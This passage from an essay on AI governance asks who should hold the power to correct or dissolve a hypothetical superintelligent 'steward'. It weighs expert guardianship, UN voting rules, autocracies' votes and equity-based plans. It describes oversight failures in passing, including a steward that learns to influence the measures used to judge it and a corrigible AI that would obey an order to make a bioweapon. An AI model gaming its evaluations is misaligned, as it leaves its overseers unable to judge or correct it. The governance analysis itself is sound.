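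The survey also asked about something close to the outcome-based view. Pew Research Center reports that a median of 58 per cent approved of a system in which experts, not elected officials, make the decisions. If the world's people voted to give experts this authority, it would rest on the people's choice rather than on the experts being the best judges.

### Guardians and bosses

Robert Dahl wrote a well-known critique of guardianship, his term for rule by a minority with superior knowledge. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that guardians would need moral understanding as well as technical knowledge, and the virtue to use both for the common good. Technical experts can estimate the risk of a course of action, but they can't work out from that estimate how much risk other people should bear. According to Rost's summary, Dahl found these demands practically impossible to meet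 and could identify no group that had shown the necessary competence. Dahl had already applied the argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) to a case much like the keys.

Rost points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. This would weaken Dahl's case against the steward's rule, but not his case against a small group of key-holders, who would be ordinary people facing greater temptation.

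An instrumentalist can accept all of this, because it is mostly a prediction that guardians would govern badly. Arneson could agree and conclude that democracy is the best available tool. David Estlund's objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008) is harder for an instrumentalist to accept. Estlund grants that some people may know better than others what should be done, but says it doesn't follow that they may rule. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to decide what he eats. Estlund calls this inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He thinks authority needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that a well-educated elite has biases that nobody has yet identified, and that these do more harm than its education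 does good.

Rost finds the same distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a proprietary program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, but not to let it determine the sentence. Even perfect accuracy would not have given the program the right to decide who went to prison.

Instrumentalists can ask Estlund what makes the majority boss. If 4.1 billion people vote to dissolve the steward, they impose their choice on 3.9 billion others, and it isn't obvious that outnumbering people gives anyone a better right to rule them than knowing more does. Estlund can answer that equal votes at least don't require anyone to accept a disputed ranking of who is wise. But he also thinks democracy's authority depends partly on its making better decisions than a coin toss would, so even on his view an incompetent enough electorate could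 lose its authority. He and the instrumentalists then agree that outcomes set a minimum standard, but disagree about whether exceeding it earns anyone extra power.

Whether a world electorate would meet the standard is an open question. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss a related dispute over whether experts or the people affected should choose an AI system's norms. Those who favour the people affected sometimes appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

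But Steingrüber and Baum observe that the theorem can also be used to argue for experts. Nine experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time do as well as those 101 voters. Thousands of voters would do better than the nine experts, but only if the voters don't share the same mistakes, which is hard to guarantee when everyone learns about the steward from the same sources. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. There may be one when the question is whether a correction will break a dam, but this is much less clear when people disagree about how to balance the needs of farms against those of cities. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone. They suggest, for example, that the public could supply the relevant reasons and experts could add any that were missing.

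### Rost's six tests

Rost explains why a long record of good results would be hard to interpret, which matters to an instrumentalist who hopes to cite one and avoid the argument about who is boss. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* sets six tests for any arrangement that gives an AI system a role in government, and applies them to a superintelligence with a fixed mandate. Each test is a necessary condition, so a proposal that fails one is inadequate.

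| Test | What people would need | Result for a bounded superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons for its rule that they can assess | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | The ability to see what it does, demand an explanation and impose sanctions | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | The ability to correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, but might yield to technical progress |
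| Non-domination | Effective control over its power to interfere | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | A guarantee that it acts only where lower levels can't | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | A way to cope if it breaks down | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself and would occur in any version of the arrangement. Subsidiarity fails because success makes the mandate grow. A legislature that sees the steward manage rivers well puts it in charge of ports, then fisheries. Each transfer is democratic, but together they leave the legislature with little to do. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. Rost thinks having several AI systems check one another might reduce that dependence, and independently enforced limits might keep the mandate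 from growing.

The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are more fundamental, because theories of both assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens who can't follow a steward's reasoning, even with full access to it, can't judge its reasons or tell when it is acting arbitrarily. Rost adds that checks which normally work separately would fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its officials and replace them. With a superintelligence, all of these checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so losing that ability weakens them all.

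One could object that a ruler nobody can understand was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on these tests, and that central banks, for example, largely satisfy accountability. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that an instrumentalist has to accept all six. She could reject legitimacy and non-domination on the grounds that they already assume people are entitled to a say, and ask only whether the steward governs well.

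### Few overseers or many

Rost calls this response the strongest case for AI governance, but argues that it leads to a regress. To know whether the steward governs well, somebody has to evaluate its results independently, using measures such as deaths from floods or the price of grain. Somebody must then judge whether those measures capture what people care about, which may take an ability that the steward has and its overseers lack. The steward could also learn to influence the measures people use to judge it.

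Rost uses the regress against the AI system's own authority, but it also makes it hard to choose human key-holders by results. If the steward is far enough ahead of everyone, a hydrologist may be no better able than a farmer to judge whether its fifty-year water plan is wise. That would weaken the claim, made by supporters of a small expert group, that its members would be better judges than the public. The group's record wouldn't settle the matter either, because knowing whether its past corrections were improvements requires knowing what the steward would have achieved without them.

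A large electorate has the same problem. If most voters rely on the steward's own account of its work, eight billion votes may contain little more independent judgement than a few dozen. The regress therefore counts against any group, small or large, that claims authority to correct the steward because it can judge the steward well.

This argument has less force against complaints that don't require people to understand what went wrong. A farmer can tell that her well is dry. Millions of people in different places will notice different failures, and a committee that sees only summaries could miss them. But farmers wouldn't notice if the steward's goals began to shift while the wells were still full, though a few engineers with the right tools might. There is a good case, based on results alone, for letting very many people raise an alarm and having specialists investigate. Rost also suggests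 limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes, which would leave both groups with more they could check.

The regress is a bigger problem for the outcome-based view than for its rivals. On the all-subjected view, the farmer gets a share in the keys because the steward rules her, however badly she judges its plans, although her share is worth less to her if she can't tell when to use it. An instrumentalist can justify giving someone a key only by how well that person would use it. If nobody can tell who would use the keys best, instrumentalists can still rule out obviously bad candidates, such as a known tyrant, but they may be unable to choose among the rest.

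### Choosing the people a corrigible AI obeys

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even when it has incentives to resist. Some want to build systems whose only goal is to be corrigible. Such a system would leave moral judgement mostly to its principal, the person or group whose corrections it accepts. If the principal told it to make a biological weapon, it would check that the principal understood the consequences and then make the weapon. Members of the public who used the system could correct it only if the principal let them.

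A great deal therefore depends on who the principal is, and writers on corrigible AI tend to select one by character. One suggestion is that various governments choose about five people for their wisdom, benevolence and stability. The AI would follow the group's consensus, so corrupting one member would not be enough to control the AI. A less attractive alternative is the board of a non-profit with a good record. Selecting principals by character is very close to Dahl's guardianship, and supporters of the approach accept that it fails if no suitable people exist.

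Even people who like the idea of a wise committee doubt that governments would choose one. A private search might do better. Someone could ask people she trusted to name people they trusted, look for names that came up independently, and favour older candidates who had been under great pressure without changing for the worse. But a candidate who behaves well during the test may not do so once in power, which is the same problem engineers have when they test an AI system. The search also relies on nobody trying hard to deceive her, and the chance to control a steward would give many people a reason to try.

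## Whether governments can vote for the people they rule

Governments have an advantage over a committee of wise people because nobody has to search for them. But a government that votes to dissolve the steward may be deciding for people who never chose that government and can't remove it.

A government's vote can stand in for the votes of the people it rules only if they have authorised it and it answers to them for how it votes. Its vote must also carry about as much weight per person as other governments' votes do. And everyone must have a government that votes for them, including people whose own state persecutes them. These conditions of authorisation, accountability, weight and coverage can conflict, so a rule that does better on one may do worse on another.

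### How few people a majority could represent

The simplest rule gives each of the 193 members of the United Nations one vote. The 97 smallest members, from Tuvalu (9,816 people) to Israel (9.3 million), could then outvote the other 96. Together they have about 278 million people, or 3.4 per cent of humanity, according to the mid-2023 estimates in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. A two-thirds majority takes 129 members, and the smallest 129 have about 703 million people, or 8.7 per cent. If only a bare majority of people in each of these countries supported their government, the winning side would have the support of about half as many people.

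These are extreme cases, and Israel, Libya and Nicaragua will rarely want the same thing. But individuals have unequal shares in every vote. Dividing each country's single vote by its population gives a person in Tuvalu about 146,500 times the share of a person in India.

Forethought rejects one country, one vote for this reason, and says that around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. By the same population figures, only 64 UN members would, and Mongolia only just qualifies. Greece, the hundredth smallest member, would have about 34 times the voting power per person of the United States. The count reaches about 100 only if it includes places without a UN seat, most of them dependent territories such as Guam and the Falkland Islands. Forethought's objection still holds, since a ratio of 34 to 1 is also hard to defend.

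Small states could also use this advantage without elaborate planning. Suppose the steward keeps an emergency grain reserve and divides it among countries by population, and a motion would instead give every country the same amount, so that Tuvalu got as much grain as India. The 158 members with fewer than about 42 million people would gain. If governments voted for whichever division gave them more grain, the motion would pass by 158 to 35, well over two thirds, although the 35 losing states have 80 per cent of the world's people.

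A double majority rule would stop the motion. To pass, it would need the support of most states, and those states would have to contain most of the people. The 158 states contain only about 20 per cent. The rule also protects small countries from large ones. If only population counted, India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil could vote to keep the whole reserve on their own territory, but under a double majority they would be 90 states short.

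| Rule | Fewest governments that could pass a motion | Smallest share of humanity they could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of states | 97 | 3.4 per cent |
| Two thirds of states | 129 | 8.7 per cent |
| Majority by population | 7 | Just over half |
| Double majority | 97 | Just over half |

A double majority makes every change harder, including correcting a bad steward. The 97 smallest states could no longer rewrite the steward's aims by themselves, but they could still block everyone else from doing so. If dissolution needed both majorities, governments representing 3.4 per cent of humanity could keep the steward in power. The same governments could end its mandate if it lapsed unless both majorities renewed it. The choice of default therefore matters at least as much as the choice of weights, and Rost's periodic reauthorisation would need a careful rule for what happens when a renewal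 vote fails.

Forethought prefers weighted votes with fixed weights because it worries that, after AGI, a country could seize power by rapidly growing its population with digital citizens or children raised by robots. It admits that fixed weights could end up far out of line with real populations. Ordinary population change would be enough to cause this. Nigeria's population grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to mid-2023, while Japan's shrank by 0.5 per cent. If both rates held for thirty years after the weights were set, a Nigerian would have less than half the voting power of a Japanese person. A treaty could avoid this by recalculating the weights every ten years and capping how much any country could gain, but someone would still have to decide whether digital citizens count.

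The voting weights in Forethought's project plan don't follow population very closely. The United States has about 45 per cent of the people in the nine founding countries but would get 52 per cent of the weighted vote. The extra seven points would give it a majority, so they look more like a concession to secure American membership than a correction of unequal representation.

### Governments that nobody authorised

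Weighting governments' votes by population makes the authorisation problem worse. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, using expert assessments collected by the V-Dem Institute. About 6 billion people, or 74 per cent of humanity, live in the autocracies. Autocracies would therefore have about half the votes if every government had one, and about three quarters if votes were weighted by population.

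Of these 6 billion people, 2.3 billion live in what V-Dem calls closed autocracies, which hold no real multiparty elections for national power. Most of the others can vote, but in elections that V-Dem does not consider free and fair. It is hard to see how a government that jails its opponents could convey a farmer's consent to the steward, because what Erman and Furendal call the chain of legitimacy is already broken between the farmer and the government.

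The 74 per cent figure depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy although it holds competitive national elections. If India counted as a democracy, the share would fall to about 56 per cent. Our World in Data, which uses V-Dem's data, reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's reclassification accounts for 1.4 billion of that fall, so most of it also depends on the judgement about India. However India is classed, more than half of humanity would live under autocratic governments.

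Under a double majority, neither the democracies nor the autocracies could pass anything alone. The democracies have too few people, and the 92 autocracies would be five states short of a majority even if all of them had UN seats and voted together, which they don't. That offers some protection against a steward that serves dictators, but every correction would also need votes from some governments that their people never authorised.

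Elections don't fully solve the problem either. A Kenyan who votes for a president because of food prices isn't telling him what to do about the steward. This matters less for routine corrections, which citizens can reasonably leave to their representatives, as they do with trade negotiations. But it matters a great deal for dissolution, because a government elected to run the schools for five years would be helping to decide how everyone will be ruled for the foreseeable future.

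### Answering for a vote

In early 2003 Spain's government co-sponsored a draft Security Council resolution that would have cleared the way for war in Iraq. About nine in ten Spaniards had told the state polling institute they opposed military action. Voters removed the governing party a year later, and its successor withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq. The election came three days after the Madrid train bombings, so nobody can say how much of the result was a punishment for the war. The case shows that a democratic government can ignore its citizens at the UN even on a question they care about intensely, though one case can't show how often this happens.

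This kind of accountability works only after a decision, and only if a new government can reverse it. A new Spanish government could withdraw the country's soldiers. But if Spain's government had cast the deciding vote to dissolve a steward, voters could have removed that government a year later and still had nobody to run the flood defences. The harder a decision is to reverse, the more important it is to ask people beforehand.

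They also need to know how their government voted. Diplomats often settle sensitive matters by consensus so they don't have to take a public position. Every vote on the steward should be on the record, with reasons. Otherwise a Peruvian delegate can tell voters at home that she resisted a change she quietly supported.

### Who would turn Afghanistan's key

The Taliban have ruled Afghanistan since August 2021, but they don't hold its seat at the UN. Naseer Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat from the government they overthrew, has led the mission in New York since December 2021, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Marks 80 Years of UN Membership* (2026). The dispute is over credentials, the papers that show who may speak for a member, and not over Afghanistan's membership. The nine-state Credentials Committee has repeatedly put off a decision, which leaves the previous government's diplomats in place.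 The UN did the same when the Taliban ruled from 1996 to 2001, according to TRT World's *Afghanistan, Myanmar won't be let into UN for now*. Only Russia has recognised the Taliban as the legitimate government, according to VOA's *Afghanistan marks 80 years at U.N. as Taliban are denied country's seat*.

Myanmar's seat is in a similar position. Its army seized power in February 2021, and the ousted government's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, has stayed in New York ever since. In September 2026 the military-backed government said he held the office illegitimately, as The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026) reports. The committee still kept him, in a report dated 18 November. It decided without a vote, according to DVB's Burmese-language article *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun Kept On as Permanent UN Representative* (2026), although China and Russia,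 which back the military's government, are members. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026) carries a statement by 191 organisations welcoming the General Assembly's decision to retain him.

If Afghanistan and Myanmar had keys to the steward, who used them would depend on what a key was. If it were a vote in an assembly, Faiq would cast Afghanistan's. If it were a switch in a data centre outside Kandahar, the Taliban would control it whatever the committee decided. A scheme that used both kinds of key could give one country two rival key-holders, one with the authority to vote for it and the other with physical control of the switch.

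Neither envoy fits the conditions neatly. Kyaw Moe Tun speaks for a government that won the 2020 election, so he has a better claim to authorisation than the generals do, but nobody in Myanmar can now vote him out. Faiq's claim dates from Afghanistan's last presidential election, in 2019, and a mandate presumably weakens with age. He told VOA that his mission is to amplify the voices of Afghans, particularly women and girls, whom the Taliban have shut out of schools and work. He may represent women and girls better than the Taliban do, but Afghans had no say in choosing him after 2021. In September 2026 he skipped Afghanistan's slot in the Assembly's annual debate because he was at another event, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*. If dissolving the steward took 97 of 193 votes, missing the vote would have the same effect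 as voting against.

Any general rule has a drawback. Giving the key to whoever controls the territory would make a coup more rewarding, because the winner would get a share in power over the whole world. Leaving it with the ousted government lets other governments decide who speaks for a people, and in a close vote a nine-member committee could settle the steward's future by choosing the delegate. Freezing the key avoids both problems but leaves the population without a voice. UN bodies also don't treat the same country consistently. TRT World's *UN again blocks Myanmar military from taking UN seat*, about an earlier deferral, quotes a complaint that Kyaw Moe Tun sat in the General Assembly while Myanmar's seat on the Human Rights Council was empty.

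A charter could reduce the damage by separating two kinds of vote. A delegate whose government has lost control of its country could still object when the steward proposed to do something new to that country's people, since they have nobody better to protect them. But he would have no vote on rewriting or dissolving the steward, because that would bind billions of others on a doubtful mandate. A court with a published test, not the steward, should decide who the delegate is.

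### People whom no government represents

Taiwan has 23.3 million people, more than each of 135 UN member states, and its elected government has no seat. Beijing claims to represent Taiwan's people, but they have never had a chance to vote for or against it. Palestine, with 5.4 million people, has an observer seat but no vote. Together with Kosovo and Western Sahara, these places have about 31 million people, or 0.4 per cent of humanity. An instrumentalist might well accept a rule that includes the other 99.6 per cent. On the all-subjected view, the 31 million are still owed a say, because the steward would govern each of them as much as it governs anyone else.

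Some people have no share in choosing the government that would vote for them. Puerto Rico has 3.2 million people, more than 62 of the UN's member states have. Most are American citizens, but nobody living there can vote in a presidential election, and the president's delegate would cast the vote on the steward. The UN's population figure for Ukraine includes Crimea and the other occupied regions, so a population-weighted vote would give Kyiv extra weight for people it can't consult. Several million stateless people would be counted where they live, which would add to the weight of a government that doesn't accept them as nationals.

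The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from western Myanmar, are in the worst position. According to Burma Campaign UK, the International Court of Justice found on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against them in its army's operations of 2016 and 2017. More than 1.2 million of them now shelter in Bangladesh. The day before the ruling, the General Assembly voted 128 to 6, with 33 abstentions, for a resolution calling for their safe return and the restoration of their political and voting rights (*Bangladesh calls for global action after UN backs OIC-EU Rohingya return resolution*, 2026). Bangladesh has spoken for them, but it also insists that the solution must be found in Myanmar, so its interests differ from theirs.

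Democracy in Myanmar would not automatically give the Rohingya a voice. An elected civilian government shared power with the army in 2016 and 2017, and its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, went to The Hague in 2019 to defend the country against the charge of genocide. A government can have a real mandate from the majority and still be the last one a minority would choose to vote on its behalf. If such a government asked the steward to track the Rohingya or stop them from crossing a border, a majority of Myanmar's people might approve. A national election can therefore provide authorisation and accountability without securing coverage.

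### Accepting, discounting or excluding autocracies

Accepting autocracies' votes on the same terms as everyone else's at least brings every government into the system. Forethought warns that countries outside an AGI project might respond to the prospect of a world government with drastic action, such as stealing the model weights, cutting corners on safety or launching military strikes. Governments inside the system would have less reason to do any of this. Forethought is still reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

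Both points are reasonable, and they suggest considering what an autocrat could do with each kind of vote. If China's government can refuse to give the steward new powers over its territory, its people may gain some protection from outsiders even though they never chose that government. If it can help rewrite the steward's aims, it could try to make the steward better at censorship, which would leave its people worse off than if it had no vote. Even the power to refuse could harm them, because a government might use it to keep out a rule against torture. But the case for letting autocracies block new powers is much stronger than the case for letting them direct the steward.

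One compromise is to discount the votes of autocracies, but if votes follow population, counting those votes at half would still leave autocracies with a majority. They would have 3 billion votes, or 58 per cent, against 2.2 billion for the democracies. Their votes would have to be cut to about 37 per cent of full value just to make the two camps equal. It is also unclear what half a vote would represent. A government has no right to speak for half its people if it has no right to speak for them at all, and there is no reason to halve the people's say if they are entitled to one.

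Excluding autocracies altogether would leave the decisions to governments that represent about a quarter of humanity, and a population-weighted majority of those governments could represent just 14 per cent. It would also add to the wrong already done to people living under autocracies. A woman in Minsk can't vote her government out, and other countries would use that as a reason to deny her a say over the steward. The steward's founders would be responsible for this second wrong, even though her government committed the first. Exclusion may still be right when the alternative is to give her share of control to the ruler who took away her vote. But she would still have a claim to a say, and the founders would owe her some other form of representation.

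Exclusion would also give enormous power to whoever classified the regimes. Reclassifying India would add or remove the votes of more than a sixth of humanity. Nord and colleagues also report that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, though they still count it as an electoral democracy. A body restricted to liberal democracies would represent 7 per cent of humanity and would exclude the United States, which is supposed to lead Forethought's coalition. Founders who wanted to include the United States could admit electoral democracies too, but they would struggle to persuade anyone else that they had chosen that standard on principle.

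### Asking people as well as governments

A charter could require a government to hold a referendum before it voted on dissolving the steward or making a major change to its aims. This would address the weak mandate of governments elected on other issues. Referendums suit decisions that can wait, but not an emergency suspension when the steward seems to be failing. In a closed autocracy, the requirement would add very little, because a government that fakes elections can also fake a referendum. Observers could refuse to certify the result, but the charter would again need a rule for uncertified votes.

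A national referendum also discards the minority's votes if the government then casts its whole weight for the winning side. Suppose a country of 100 million people supports a correction by 51% to 49%, and a country of 60 million opposes it by 90% to 10%. The correction passes by 100 million to 60 million, even though 57 million individuals support it and 103 million oppose it. With bloc votes, even a double majority can pass something that only a little over a quarter of people want, because a bare majority in countries with a bare majority of the population is enough.

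Splitting each delegation's votes would fix this. The two countries could divide their votes according to the referendum, or by each party's share of seats in parliament if there was no time for one. Countries already split delegations in the International Labour Organization, where each member sends two delegates for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes individually. Governments would dislike losing the power to bargain as a bloc. A small island state might also lose some protection, since a united delegation can trade its support more effectively than a divided one. An autocrat would appoint an obedient opposition. Splitting works only where parties are free and helps only minorities that have seats in their national parliament, so it would do nothing for the Rohingya.

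Adding a second chamber elected by individuals would do more. Governments would still vote in one chamber, while the other could have constituencies that crossed borders, with seats for people from Taiwan, refugee camps and territories without votes. Such elections might not be possible in countries that don't hold free ones. Even an incomplete chamber would improve coverage, but its gaps would probably be in the autocracies where people most need representation.

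Having two chambers can also protect a bad steward, because a motion that needs both is harder to pass. Whether one chamber is enough could therefore depend on the action. Either chamber might be able to suspend the steward for thirty days, with essential services continuing, while rewriting its aims would require both. Either could also start the process of dissolving the steward, and a referendum could settle the matter if the chambers disagreed. The thirty-day limit matters because a chamber that could renew a suspension indefinitely could, in effect, dissolve the steward on its own.

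### Which state votes could be legitimate

Giving every government one vote satisfies the UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality but fails Christiano's stricter version of the state-based view, which counts only the consent of representative states. Restricting the vote to democracies does much better by his standard, at least for binding the democracies themselves. But it gives them no obvious right to direct a steward that also governs the other 6 billion people. If they want sole control, the consistent course is to limit the steward to their own territory.

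On the all-subjected view, states could vote legitimately if their people had authorised them to and someone else represented the people they leave out. The double majority with split delegations comes close to meeting these conditions among democracies. People in the rest of the world would have to rely mostly on the elected chamber to represent them. Defenders of the all-affected view could accept the same structure for decisions about the whole mandate, but for decisions about a single delta's flood defences, they would still want the people who live there to have extra weight or a veto.

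An outcome-based assessment might favour a more lopsided arrangement that let many governments, including autocracies, block an expansion of the steward's mandate but let few block a correction. That would hinder a would-be dictator without letting one government protect a failing steward. An instrumentalist would care whether either group was representative mainly as evidence of how it would behave.

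All four positions leave room for governments to act first in an emergency. If the steward started to drain a reservoir above a city, nobody should have to hold a referendum before switching it off. A government that switched it off would be acting for people it hadn't consulted, as governments do in any disaster, and could justify that for a few weeks. After that, the suspension should end unless people with a better claim to decide had confirmed it.

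## How citizens of states without keys could be represented

If the steward began to drain a reservoir above a city in Kenya, the Kenyan government might have no way to stop it. Most governments would be in this position under any scheme that gives keys to only a few. Their citizens would have to influence the steward through somebody else's key, and their influence would depend first on how the founders divide the votes.

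### Nine founders and 67 per cent

Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. A country's share of the project's equity determines its voting power. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries would get votes.

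By the United Nations' mid-2023 estimates, the nine founders have about 762 million people, or 9.4 per cent of humanity, but they would hold 67 per cent of the equity. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the vote for major decisions, which include amending the treaty and changing the constraints on the model spec. The founders would clear that threshold by a third of a percentage point, so if they agreed, the rest of the world couldn't stop them even by voting together. Outsiders would need to win over at least one founder. An average founder other than the United States would have about 1.9 per cent, which would be enough.

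The founders' margin could easily be wider, because shares that companies own or that nobody has bought carry no votes. If the two thirds is a share of the voting equity only, the United States reaches it alone whenever that equity is 78 per cent of the total or less. The founders' shares and the reserved shares come to 77 per cent, so the American government could rewrite the treaty by itself until other countries had bought more than one percentage point. This assumes that the reserved shares carry votes, which is unclear, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members in good standing. If the reserved shares carry no votes, other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 percentage points on sale before the United States lost its two thirds.

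The plan's other condition, the agreement of two thirds of the founders, would prevent this. But the draft treaty leaves out both that condition and the kill switches. These are probably oversights in what Forethought describes as work in progress, but they show how much of an outsider's protection could be lost when a summary is turned into a legal text.

The reserved shares are also insecure. To stay in good standing, a non-member must not train large AI models without permission or commit cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against members. Judging whether it has met these conditions counts as a major decision, so the founders could vote a country out of the reserve.

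### The price of a seat

Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the project's board. If all 193 UN members shared the reserve, India would get 0.92 per cent and narrowly miss a seat, although it has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people. If the founders took no part of the reserve, India would get 1.01 per cent and a seat, while China, with slightly fewer people, would just miss one. Tuvalu would get 0.026 per cent and would need nearly forty times as much to get a seat.

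This assumes that reserved equity counts as investment. If it doesn't, India and Tuvalu would both have to buy a stake. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, a 1 per cent stake would cost $10 billion. India could pay that if it wanted a seat badly enough, but it is roughly a hundred times Tuvalu's annual income.

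Forethought admits that the founding group is unjust to most of the world, but defends it on grounds of feasibility. It thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate but less feasible, and more likely to get stuck in the Security Council. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the underlying idea of giving countries other than the United States "meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions". It argues that this would secure most of the benefits of an international project while letting the United States run it from day to day.

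This might justify the American 52 per cent, but it is harder to see how it justifies giving the other founders 15 per cent instead of 14. With one point less, the founders would no longer have two thirds, and the rest of the world could block a major decision if it held and voted all the other shares. The United States seems unlikely to refuse to join over that one point.

Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, and the draft treaty promises definitive terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But outsiders may have much less to bargain with by then. Several founders got their places because they make chips or the machines chipmakers need, which they can withhold. A country with no such leverage today is unlikely to gain it after the founders have built AGI. If the new terms counted as an amendment, the founders could also settle them among themselves.

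### Buying a say

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would let people buy influence directly. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares as widely as possible, including to foreign governments and their citizens. In one version, no country could own more than about 20 per cent. Bostrom hopes that well-tested property law would protect shareholders better than a new institution could, and that rich and powerful people everywhere would defend an arrangement in which they had a stake.

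Bostrom admits that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence, but he compares his model with an alternative, an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Even if all Americans shared control equally, the national project would score about 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8 per cent of humanity. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92.

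On the same generous assumption about equality within countries, Forethought's plan would score between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on which countries bought the shares on offer, which looks better than either. But a measure of how people share votes can mislead about who has power. A country with 52 per cent of the votes decides every ordinary matter, however the other 48 per cent are cast. Bostrom's model has a similar problem. As an illustration, he suggests a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, which might go to founders. If 1 per cent of shares were in this class and the rest had one vote each, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes.

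Bostrom's proposal gives outside governments other ways to influence the company. They could regulate AI products at home, sue the company in American courts if its charter committed it to the public benefit, or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their soil. Charities and public funds could buy shares for people too poor to invest. These are advantages over a closed national project. But Bostrom means the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and it suits a steward badly. Shareholders who dislike a company can sell their shares and leave, but a steward would still govern people who had sold their shares in it. A government in a debt crisis might also have to sell the shares that give its citizens their only say.

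### A grain rule and a dissolution

Two hypothetical disputes can test how well citizens of states without keys would fare. In the first, harvests fail across several continents, and the steward sends emergency grain to key-holding states first, reasoning that unrest there would endanger its own machines. Kenyans and Bangladeshis go hungry and want the rule changed, but the key-holders are satisfied with it.

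Ten years later, the key-holders want to dissolve the steward because it is expensive and they have begun to fear it. But it runs Bangladesh's flood defences, and Bangladesh would need years to train enough engineers to take over.

People without keys need to be able to start a correction in the grain dispute and stop a dissolution in the other dispute. In both, they also need to be able to remove a representative who fails them. The table shows how well eight ways of representing them meet these needs.

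| Channel | Change the grain rule | Stop the dissolution | Remove the representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual representation | Only if key-holders' voters insist | Only if key-holders' voters insist | No |
| Trusteeship | Through a court, if there is one | Through a court, if there is one | Only if the court can |
| Reserved votes | Can propose but not pass | Only with a large enough share | At national elections, where they are free |
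| Shared seats | Can propose but not pass | Only with allies | Indirectly, if at all |
| Right to trigger review | Can force a reconsideration | Can delay it | People can act for themselves |
| Collective veto | No | Yes | At national elections, where they are free |
| Exemption | No | No | At national elections, where they are free |
| Benefit-sharing | No | No | Nobody represents them |

### Virtual representation

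In 1765 Britain wanted to tax its American colonies, which elected no members of Parliament. Thomas Whately, a Treasury official, argued that Parliament represented the colonists "virtually", just as it represented the great majority of people in Britain, who also had no vote. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied that British voters could hardly tax their neighbours who couldn't vote without taxing themselves, whereas taxing Americans would save them money.

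Edmund Burke gave virtual representation its best-known defence in a 1792 letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe. He thought someone could represent people who hadn't chosen him if he shared their interests and sympathies, though he doubted that this would last without some actual representation to support it. He had rejected the idea for the American colonies in a 1775 speech, mocking the notion that virtual representation could cross the Atlantic when Parliament had found it inadequate for Wales.

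Dulany's argument applies directly to the steward, because voters in the key-holding states have interests opposed to those of the people they would be representing. They eat the grain that Kenyans want, and they would save money if Bangladesh's flood defences were not funded. Some might support those people anyway, especially voters with family abroad. Several hundred thousand British people have Bangladeshi roots, and a British government might listen to them, but Britain would have only a few per cent of the votes.

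Virtual representation works better when outsiders and insiders face the same danger. If the steward began to neglect everyone's flood defences, Dutch voters would probably press for a correction that also helped Bangladesh. Virtual representation is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a steward that fails everyone, but it offers little protection against one that favours its key-holders.

### Trusteeship and the case of Namibia

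A trustee has to act for other people even when her own interests differ from theirs. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent treat public authority as this kind of relationship, in which anyone with discretionary power over another person's interests holds it for that person's sake, as a guardian does for a child. They argue that states owe such duties to the people under their power, and that international law also makes states joint trustees for humanity in some respects.

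Key-holders who accepted this would have to change the grain rule, since a trustee may not feed herself first from the property she manages. They could still dissolve the steward but would have to arrange for someone else to maintain the flood defences. This seems a good account of how they ought to behave. It also fits the case of a steward, because people who can't escape a power are especially vulnerable to whoever controls it.

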